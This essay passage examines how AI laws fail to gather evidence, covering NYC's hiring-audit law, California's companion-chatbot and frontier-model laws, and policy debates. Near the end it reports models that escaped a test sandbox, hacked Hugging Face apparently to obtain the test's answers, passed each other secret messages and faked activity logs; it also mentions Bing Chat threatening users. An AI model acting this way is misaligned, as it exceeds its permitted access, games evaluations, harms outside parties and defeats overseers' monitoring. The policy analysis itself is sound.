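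The exception is information that becomes more valuable in combination. Stephenson imagines a decision that is worth 10 to everyone involved if it rests on two pieces of information, but only 3 if it rests on one. Each piece costs 6 to obtain. One official responsible for both would have to pay 12 to gain 10, and so would collect neither. If two officials are responsible for one piece each, either has reason to collect theirs if the other does, because paying 6 raises the value from 3 to 10. Both could still collect nothing if each expects the other not to act. If they work in turn, the second will collect their piece once the first has finished.

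In research on chatbots and suicide, one finding can make the next more valuable, because estimating the deaths that a law prevents requires both the rate of poor replies and the risk that each one adds. Two states, or a state and a health agency, could therefore do better by dividing the work than one body would by doing all of it, though someone would first have to arrange the division. Stephenson suspects that overlapping research, where one finding makes the next less valuable, is more common.

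### Why companies avoid records of danger

Companies hold much of the evidence that lawmakers need, or could produce it more cheaply than anyone else. Wagner (2004), writing about pollution and toxic products in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that they often have good reasons not to produce it. Wagner builds on Lyndon (1989), *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity*. In Lyndon's analysis, safety research is expensive and often inconclusive, and customers seldom reward it because they can't check one company's claims or compare them with another's. Testing can also hurt a product more than it helps. A reassuring result covers only the few harms the test looked for, but a finding of cancer in rats does lasting damage to a product even if nobody knows how far the result applies to people.

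The law adds to these reasons. In an American injury suit the plaintiff usually has to prove that the product caused the harm, and the company's own research may supply the proof. Wagner also expects regulators to respond to bad news with fines and restrictions more often than with rewards. And companies have the same difficulty as states, in that competitors can use published research without paying for it. (US pesticide law tries to reduce this problem by making competitors share the cost of required tests.)

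Suppose a safety study costs a company $2 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a danger, which would lead to $40 million in claims and lost sales. A reassuring result would bring in only $1 million, because customers wouldn't fully believe it. The company's expected loss from doing the study is 2 + 12 − 0.7 = $13.3 million. If a regulator catches a quarter of the companies that skip the study, the fine has to exceed $53 million before testing is cheaper. These figures are invented, and they leave out the claims the company would face if somebody else discovered the danger.

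Wagner's cases suggest that companies can put off that discovery for a long time. Johnson & Johnson received 150 serious complaints about its tampons between 1975 and 1980. In 1980 the Centers for Disease Control noticed an outbreak of toxic shock syndrome, linked it to tampons, and asked manufacturers for their safety research, but received almost nothing. The agency then ran a second study and identified the bacterium responsible within three to four weeks. When a case against Johnson & Johnson came to trial, the company still hadn't studied whether tampon use was related to infection.

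Ignorance can also hurt the company. Merrell Dow did little safety testing on Bendectin, a drug taken during pregnancy, and lost early lawsuits partly for that reason. Later research suggested that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if at all, so better testing might have protected the company. Wagner's cases come largely from litigation, which tends to uncover concealment. Companies that tested their products and quietly fixed them would rarely be among them, so the cases can't show how common deliberate ignorance is.

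*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* applies the argument to AI. It quotes legal advice warning companies about engineers who email reports of possible design faults, because opposing lawyers may later use those emails in court. It also cites Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users after its release in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional decisions that led to them. Such a report would have helped other developers and researchers but embarrassed Microsoft.

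Some AI companies have publicly committed to assessing the risks of their systems, even though silence might seem safer. But voluntary disclosure, the paper argues, can be selective and favor the company. It proposes laws that require documentation and make it available to regulators, courts and, in redacted form, the public. Courts could also compare a company's documents with those of its peers. Keeping no records would no longer be the safe choice, and a company that expected outsiders to read its risk assessments would have a reason to manage the risks better. These are mostly process rules, which the paper describes as much less burdensome than substantive ones.

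A duty to disclose doesn't guarantee useful data, however. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* argues that environmental disclosure rules often produce too much of the wrong information and fail to change behavior. An AI company could likewise give a regulator masses of test results that have little to do with how people use its product. Lawmakers have to know which facts matter to write a good disclosure rule, and they may not know if they lack evidence.

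Companies would still stay silent about risks under a single national law. A broad act that punished them for known risks, without requiring them to look for risks, could spread that silence to more subjects. Having many jurisdictions probably makes the problem somewhat worse, since a report filed in one state may help plaintiffs and prosecutors in others. Narrow rules can help or hurt, depending on what they require. Tennessee's felony law applies to companies that "knowingly" train AI for certain purposes, so a prosecutor would want a company's internal records to show what it knew. A narrow law that required incident reports would give the company a reason to keep those records.

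### How drafting adds to the gap

Even willing companies and researchers can produce little useful evidence if legislators write incompatible laws. If one state counts a chatbot conversation as high-risk when a user mentions suicide, and another only when the user describes a plan, their figures will be hard to compare, like the figures on pipeline leaks that Alberta's reviewers studied. The main cause is that there are many jurisdictions, but narrow lawmaking contributes because two bills in the same state can define "chatbot" differently. A broad law would at least give that state one definition.

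Evaluation also needs money. A legislature has to fund it from this year's budget, but the results may arrive after the next election and may embarrass the law's sponsors. These problems aren't limited to narrow laws or to states. National governments have far more money than an American state, but the OECD's figures show that they often leave out measurement too.

Copying laws before their results are known is mostly a problem when many jurisdictions legislate separately. Copying can be useful, and Callander and Harstad cite research showing that successful policies spread between similar American states. But they also cite scholars who warn that researchers often can't tell whether a policy spread or separate governments learned the same lesson on their own. The fact that many legislatures have passed a law is therefore weak evidence that it works, particularly if they passed it quickly.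 The nine states whose companion chatbot laws take effect in 2027 passed them too soon to have learned much from the first three.

In the earlier example, if one state passed the ban after a shocking news story and the other nine copied it, the ten would pay 400. If all ten had done nothing, their expected loss would have been 300. A shared study followed by the right decision would have cost 170 on average, including the study itself. The ten bans would also leave no comparison group, and the legislators who voted for them would have less reason to pay for a study that might prove them wrong.

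## Two AI laws examined: hiring audits and companion chatbots

New York City has enforced a law on AI hiring tools since July 2023, long enough for researchers and state auditors to check its results. Companies don't start reporting under California's newer law on companion chatbots until July 2027, but its wording already limits what the reports can show. Each law covers a single issue and requires companies to disclose information, so they are a good test of the critics' claim that single-issue laws seldom collect the data good policy needs.

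### What New York City's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, covers "automated employment decision tools", software that screens or scores people for hiring or promotion. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

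The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the group with the highest selection rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

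Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The ratio is noisy when groups are small. Suppose a tool favors neither sex and advances 45% of applicants. With 100 men and 100 women, chance alone will produce a ratio of 0.8 or lower about one time in six. Employers also don't have to publish these figures for human recruiters, so applicants can't tell from an audit whether the people who used to do the screening were any fairer.

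Employers largely decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A company that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a work sample therefore needs an audit. Another company using the same software doesn't need one if it gives the score 30% and the interview 40%. Outsiders can't see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion about whether it is covered.

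### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as if they were applying for jobs, with up to 30 minutes per employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

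An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and reject the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document, some legal and some not: the employer may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, may still be looking for an auditor, may have chosen not to post its audit, may have posted it somewhere hard to find, or may send its notices by email.

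The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers use a covered tool, which is unknown. The 14 published audits would mean that half had complied if 28 employers used one, but only 7% if 200 did. When the researchers had Consumer Reports email the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the search had missed.

The sample was also limited mostly to employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place only a few months after enforcement began. A later search of warehouses or restaurants might give a different count, but it would have the same problem.

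The audits that employers published looked reassuring. Of the 18 reports, 13 were distinct, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. However, in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began, and it didn't respond to the researchers.

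Not publishing an audit can cost a company less than publishing one. If a missing audit counts as one violation a day, the fines come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. Wagner described the same incentive for makers of toxic products, but here the law orders the company to publish the evidence that a plaintiff could use.

### What the published audits contain

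By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, after a search that took hundreds of hours. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. (Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap again doesn't prove a violation.)

Here the results look worse, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is partly because the two studies counted different things. The 13 earlier reports had about 30 ratios each, and about 2% of those ratios were low. If low ratios occurred randomly at that rate, about half of all reports would contain at least one. But Gerchick and colleagues counted individual audits, and a report often contains several, so the later sample probably did have a larger share of low ratios. All the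 low ratios in the later sample came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where the groups are often smaller and chance affects the ratios more.

Missing data makes the ratios even less certain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the earlier example another 20 applicants hadn't stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If the tool had instead advanced all 20 women, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1, so the same audit is consistent with either a fairly serious disparity or none.

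Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the necessary figures. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumes all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being tested, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure falls to 28%.

An audit may also contain little information about the employer that posts it. The law lets employers pool data with other users of the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. About one in six reports used artificial test data, and in some of these the auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results gave applicants no information about the tool.

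Researchers also can't easily follow a tool over time. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024. Some companies posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results, and the city keeps no public collection of audits. Comparing the two years therefore requires copies that outside researchers happened to save.

The law may still have changed what employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had given them up for jobs in New York City. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly human recruiters treated them, and the law produces no data on that.

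### How the city enforced it

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

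The department had mostly relied on complaints, which often didn't reach it. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for a consulting firm that conducts these bias audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.)

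How the 32 companies were chosen matters more than the count of 17. Timko and Schmidt report that the companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had listed employers with published audits. The city's review therefore couldn't have caught a company that used a biased tool and posted no audit.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. But an agency that hears few complaints and checks only companies with published audits would see little evidence even if noncompliance were common. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations. Those it declined included proposals to study why it received so few complaints and to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's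 auditors concluded that it did. If they are right, the passive approach was at least partly the department's own choice.

Since then, the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. But the early actions that Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) described in April concerned matters such as hotel fees and delivery workers' pay, and none was a case under Local Law 144.

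New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect workers, but the study covers only the city's own employees, so it won't show how many private employers use the tools. In September the council's speaker proposed more bills, including one that would require outside validation of AI systems sold in the city, as Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*.

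Other legislatures have borrowed from the New York law but left out its audits. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, uses a similar framework but requires notices to applicants and employees instead, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut courts may consider a company's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers have a reason to test, but they don't have to publish the results. Illinois prohibits AI use that has a discriminatory effect and requires notices, and its draft rules would make employers keep records for four years. Those records could help investigators, but neither state will have even the incomplete set of impact ratios that New York has.

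### What California's chatbot law will count

Lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers preceded the chatbot laws. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that its product had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought a similar suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October of that year. The law bars companies from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual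 images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 1, 2027, each company must send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from it online. The report must give the number of crisis referrals the company issued in the previous calendar year and describe the company's protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for keeping the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. It must contain "only" these items, and no personal information about users.

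The word "only" excludes the number of users, the number of conversations and the users' ages from the report. A company could publish those figures elsewhere, but the law doesn't require it to. The total counts referrals, so one person who receives ten adds ten to it. The clause isn't explicit about whether to count users in other states. If one company reports its national total and another reports only Californians, readers could easily mistake the gap for a difference in safety.

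Another provision requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law offers no guidance on which methods are suitable. The law also doesn't include these measurements in the list of what companies must report, so the state won't receive the data they collect on how often users express suicidal thoughts.

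Even a perfect count would be hard to read. Suppose three chatbots each have a million users in a year, of whom 10,000 express suicidal thoughts, and each user receives at most one referral. The chatbots differ only in how well they detect these users (all figures invented):

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at risk who get a referral | 6,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Users at risk whom the system misses | 4,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
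| Other users who get a referral | 4,950 | 990 | 29,700 |
| Referrals in the state report | 10,950 | 9,990 | 39,200 |

Chatbot B is much better than A at finding people at risk, yet it reports fewer referrals. Chatbot C misses the fewest people, but about three quarters of its referrals go to users who never expressed suicidal thoughts. A newspaper could cite C's referral total as proof that it is the most dangerous of the three, while the company could cite the same total as proof that it is the most careful.

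A denominator, such as the number of users, would show whether referrals had grown only because use had grown, but it wouldn't help rank these three chatbots, which have the same number of users. To tell good detection from frequent false alarms, the state would need to either have independent reviewers grade a sample of conversations or run the same test messages on every product.

The reports will also lack a baseline, because the law took effect in January 2026 and the first reports will cover that year. They won't include the number of referrals companies were issuing voluntarily before then.

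Some companies may file no report. The law covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" but exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot has to judge whether the law covers it, at least until a court decides. If the company files nothing, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law, the same null compliance that the students faced in New York. The uncertainty is less likely to last under the chatbot law because a plaintiff can sue and ask a court to settle the question, whereas job applicants have no right to sue under Local Law 144.

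### The evidence that California dropped

Earlier versions of the bill would have required more of companies. They would have had to track and report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Independent auditors would have checked the systems regularly, and companies would have had to publish a summary of the findings. A second committee's analysis for the California Legislature still includes the audits, and it lists an industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet as opposing the bill. A later legislative analysis describes a narrower reporting duty that covers only referral counts and protocols.

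The earlier version would have distinguished between users raising the subject of suicide and the chatbot raising it. That difference matters because a user's distress may have causes other than the chatbot, but the product itself may be at fault if it raises the subject first. The figure the state receives under the final law doesn't separate the two. The earlier figures would also have had flaws, since companies would have chosen their own detection methods, but auditors could at least have examined those methods.

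The other chatbot laws may not fill the gap. New York's companion law, which took effect two months before California's, requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine, but no annual report to the state. So New York won't have a referral count to compare with California's, even for a chatbot that serves both states. Tennessee's study of how to regulate chatbots could recommend better measures, but it doesn't require companies to supply data.

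A company that counts referrals nationally would send every state the same number, even if the states whose laws start in 2027 copied California's clause word for word.

### Narrowness, enforcement or drafting

The data gap in the California bill comes from the text that legislators chose. The bill's narrow scope can't explain the gap, because the bill covered the same kind of product before and after legislators removed its audits. Weak enforcement can't explain it either, because no company has had to file a report yet. A broad AI act with the same reporting clause would produce the same uninformative count.

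In New York, drafting and enforcement both contributed. The law could have required every large employer to tell the city each year whether it used a covered tool. Some would have answered falsely, but an inspector can check a false "no", while an employer's silence has at least seven possible explanations. The law could also have required employers to send their audits to the city, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, so that a company couldn't replace last year's results without the city knowing.

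Better enforcement could have made up for much of this. Suppose the department had picked 200 employers at random, examined how they hired, and found that 60 used covered tools. It could have estimated that about 30% of all employers used them, give or take six percentage points, and it would have known how many of the 60 had a proper audit. The city would have learned more from this than from its review of 32 companies that had already published. Such a survey would have required employers' cooperation or the legal power to compel it, and staff who could judge whether a tool met the definition.

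The critics are right that fragmented authority explains some of the gap. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures that may suggest discrimination, while a different agency, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, pursues discrimination cases. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered employers protection in return for publishing an honest audit. A single authority responsible for both audits and enforcement could have made that offer. The city can regulate employers within its borders, but most of them lease their tools from vendors elsewhere, which hold the training data a thorough audit would need. A national law could cover those vendors even if it dealt only with hiring.

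Defenders can reply that legislators passed these laws mainly to protect people, not to produce statistics. If a chatbot refers a teenager to a crisis line and the teenager calls, the call helps whether or not anybody counts it. A law can save lives without visibly changing death records, so it would be wrong to repeal one just because nobody could measure its effect.

The defense works better for California than for New York. SB 243 requires companies to protect users directly, and the report is an additional requirement. Local Law 144 was supposed to protect applicants mainly by giving them information. If trained students with half an hour per employer usually couldn't find an audit, most applicants won't either, and those who do may learn little from it. In that case, the lack of good data also means the law is failing to protect applicants.

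Privacy is a reasonable concern in California, since people tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts that they may have told nobody else. That concern justifies banning personal information from the reports, but not leaving out the total number of users, which identifies nobody and which companies generally already know.

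## How missing evidence shapes the choice of rule

A legislature that doesn't know how often chatbots harm teenagers can still require a notice, order audits, set an age limit or ban the product. The critics' fourth premise is that missing facts lead lawmakers to pick a different rule from the one they would have picked with good data. This premise is hard to test because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done with facts it didn't have. The laws on frontier models come closest to a test, because some of the missing facts became available in the summer of 2026, after California had made its choice.

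### What lawmakers need to know for each rule

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes substantive rules, which govern what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The paper accepts that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but not a process rule, because process rules can produce the missing understanding.

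Every type of rule still depends on some facts:

| Rule | What lawmakers need to know first |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which facts matter, whether companies can produce them, and who will use them |
| Registration | Which visible feature of a system, such as its size, tracks its risk |
| Auditing | What a good result looks like, and who is competent and independent enough to check |
| Licensing | What standard makes a system safe enough, and how an agency would test for it |
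| Age limit | At what age the risk falls, whether age checks work, and what minors would use instead |
| Ban | Whether the harm outweighs the benefits, and whether the substitutes are worse |
| Liability | Whether courts can trace an injury to the product, and whether the company can pay |

Lawmakers need the least evidence in advance when they rely on liability. But a plaintiff must then prove what caused one person's injury, often without general data on the product.

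In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues find practical problems with each of the first four rules. Disclosure can require information that nobody knows how to collect. For example, existing methods struggle to explain why a modern AI system made a particular prediction. Registration may rest on criteria that don't reflect risk. Auditors need uniform criteria, but "fairness" has several mathematical definitions that a system often can't satisfy together. Licensing requires a standard that makes sense for every use of a system, and it may protect large companies from competitors. All four rules need officials with technical expertise, and Guha and colleagues found no US agency with the position and resources to audit AI systems.

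The proof a rule needs depends on how much harm it would prevent as well as on its cost, so a mild rule can need as much proof as a strict one. In the earlier example, a ban that cost 40 and prevented a harm worth 100 was worth passing if the chance of harm was above 40%. If a disclosure rule cost 2 but prevented 5% of that harm, it would have the same threshold, because a 40% chance of preventing a loss of 5 is worth 2.

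The information the disclosure rule produces can justify it at a lower chance of harm. At a 30% chance of harm, knowing the truth was worth 18 to one state. A disclosure rule that cost 2 and prevented no harm directly would be worth adopting in that case if it had a better than one-in-nine chance of revealing the truth. However, someone would have to read the disclosures, and the legislature would have to be willing to act on them.

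### Why disclosure is the easy choice

A legislator can propose mandatory disclosure without proving that a product is dangerous. People who fear AI and people who think the fears are overblown can both vote for it, since each side can expect the disclosures to prove that side right. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

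California first considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure. It also required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Eight members of Congress had called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept disclosure duties but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement.

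New York's approach changed in a similar way. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says that New York ultimately replicated California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, across these laws and bills in other states, that developers should have to publish safety frameworks.

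The critics' premise predicts this, but lobbying could also explain it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. The two explanations are hard to separate because opponents used the lack of evidence as an argument. Still, both legislatures had passed the stricter versions with the same facts missing, though the lack of evidence probably made those versions easier for opponents to defeat.

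### Bans after vivid cases

Missing evidence can also push lawmakers toward rules that are too strict. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described availability cascades. People tend to think a danger is more likely if they can easily recall an example of it. A striking case gets people talking, which makes the danger seem more plausible and gets more people talking. Some take other people's alarm as evidence, and others keep their doubts to themselves because doubting looks callous. Activists and companies can start a cascade on purpose, and the danger may be real or imaginary.

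After a teenager's death, legislators considering a chatbot ban have no figures to show whether such deaths are rare or common. Supporters of the ban can still cite the case, while those who think the ban goes too far cannot show that the case is unusual.

Guha and colleagues compare the alarm about AI with earlier alarm about synthetic biology. In 2010 the head of a biotechnology company announced the first life form to come "out of a computer". Congress held a hearing, and the press worried about amateurs building viruses at home. One article described a hypothetical virus aimed at the president's DNA. A later study by the Wilson Center, a think tank, found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics.

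In 2023, students at MIT spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Reports like this contributed to proposals to license or restrict AI models. But Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. The missing fact was the marginal risk, or how much the chatbots added to what a person could already do.

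The comparison doesn't show that the risk is still small, because models have become far more capable since 2023. False alarms are also easy to recognize in hindsight. The members of Congress who dismissed SB 1047's concerns as hypothetical could have cited synthetic biology too, but within two years AI models had broken out of a test and attacked another company.

### Age checks borrowed from social media

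Lawmakers who know little about a new product may regulate it with a rule designed for an older one. The GUARD Act, a bill that US senators introduced in October 2025, would make chatbot companies verify users' ages and bar minors from companion chatbots. Social media companies already face similar rules in several places.

Teenagers use social media largely because their friends do, so if an age limit removes most of a class, the rest have less reason to stay. A chatbot gives the same replies whether or not a teenager's friends use it. An age limit that many teenagers evade could therefore still do some good on social media but much less on chatbots.

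The mix of users matters too. Suppose an age check correctly stops 90% of minors but also wrongly stops 5% of adults, and that each product has a million users:

| | Social media app | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Minors among the users | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Minors stopped | 270,000 | 45,000 |
| Adults wrongly stopped | 35,000 | 47,500 |
| Adults as a share of those stopped | 11% | 51% |

Most of the people the check stops on the app are underage, but most of those the same check stops on the chatbot are adults. Adults stopped by mistake then have to show identification or leave. These figures are invented, and a chatbot company might do better because it can also estimate a user's age from the conversations. But a legislature needs real figures for chatbots before it can assume that a rule for social media will suit them.

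### How much proof to demand

Some people want lawmakers to wait for more evidence. *Pitfalls* quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argues against new AI rules until researchers understand the marginal risks. It also quotes Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University center on geopolitics and technology, who called rules on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because there was no massive evidence of it. But New York City's hiring law produced too little data to tell how common discrimination by AI tools is, so the missing evidence doesn't show that the tools don't discriminate.

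Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others took a more moderate position in a 2024 article, which *Pitfalls* criticizes at length. They wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers made major policy commitments. They also proposed four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk. *Pitfalls* calls these "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when researchers had met them. It adds that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article didn't list.

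*Pitfalls* compares such demands with past campaigns to delay regulation. It prints three similar-sounding quotations without their sources and asks readers to guess where each came from. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from the 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

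But similar wording doesn't show that the tobacco and AI arguments are equally bad. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence of mass casualties from AI. *Pitfalls* also takes its examples from dangers that turned out to be real. Including synthetic biology would make waiting look more reasonable.

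The paper is more persuasive on why existing evidence can mislead. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and they can't have data on harms that haven't happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. Those nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because a spacecraft with a 28% chance of failing on each launch would still survive nine in a row about one time in twenty.

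The two sides support many of the same measures. Many supporters of evidence-based policy now also want policy to generate evidence. They favor testing before release, more public disclosure, better monitoring of harms afterward, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. *Pitfalls* calls for most of these measures too but puts more emphasis on legal duties. The two sides disagree more sharply about what lawmakers should do about severe risks while they wait for evidence.

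Lawmakers could agree on a response before the evidence arrives. For example, a law could require outside audits once models from two companies had attacked outside systems. A lawmaker who expects this to happen next year and one who thinks it never will could both vote for that law.

### Whether process rules are cheap

*Pitfalls* argues that process rules are usually far less burdensome than substantive ones. If a registration rule covers too many companies, some of them do unnecessary paperwork, which it considers negligible compared with the risks. It also notes that leading developers have publicly committed to the most burdensome measures it proposes, such as risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* similarly says that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do.

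A rule that requires what companies already do costs them little, partly because they don't have to change much. It can still help by making disclosures more uniform and making it easier to catch companies that don't keep their promises. California's legislature gave this reason in SB 53, finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. A rule that made companies look for dangers they would rather not know about would produce more new information, but companies would resist the rule more.

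Process rules also vary in cost. Guha and colleagues describe auditing as effective but expensive. California kept costs down in two ways that also reduce what the public learns. It placed the heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and it let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

A company may worry less about the paperwork of disclosure than about consequences such as lawsuits and stricter rules. *Pitfalls* replies that new rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it. That is a good answer from the public's point of view, but it won't reassure a company that expects the information to be damaging.

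In the paper's February 2025 comparison of countries, the United States had one of 15 evidence-seeking measures, a government AI institute, and partial proposals for two more. The European Union had nine in full. State laws have since changed the US count. SB 53 requires, at least in part, seven of the missing measures: basic information about models, risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, descriptions of security, public documentation, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Illinois has added independent audits. But SB 53 still doesn't require companies to monitor how people use their models after release and report the effects, which would provide the data for a denominator.

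### What the frontier laws have revealed

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An equally capable model trained with less computing power could fall outside the law. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a covered model.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum safety standard. When developers release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from models they use internally.

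Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behavior.

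In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. They found a flaw in a service that connected the test environment to the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

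A state official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, but that is debatable. The fourth kind of reportable incident doesn't require injury or catastrophic harm, although KQED describes the law as covering only incidents that cause one or the other. In late August, after the official had testified, outside investigators from the nonprofit METR reported that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the incident might qualify if it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

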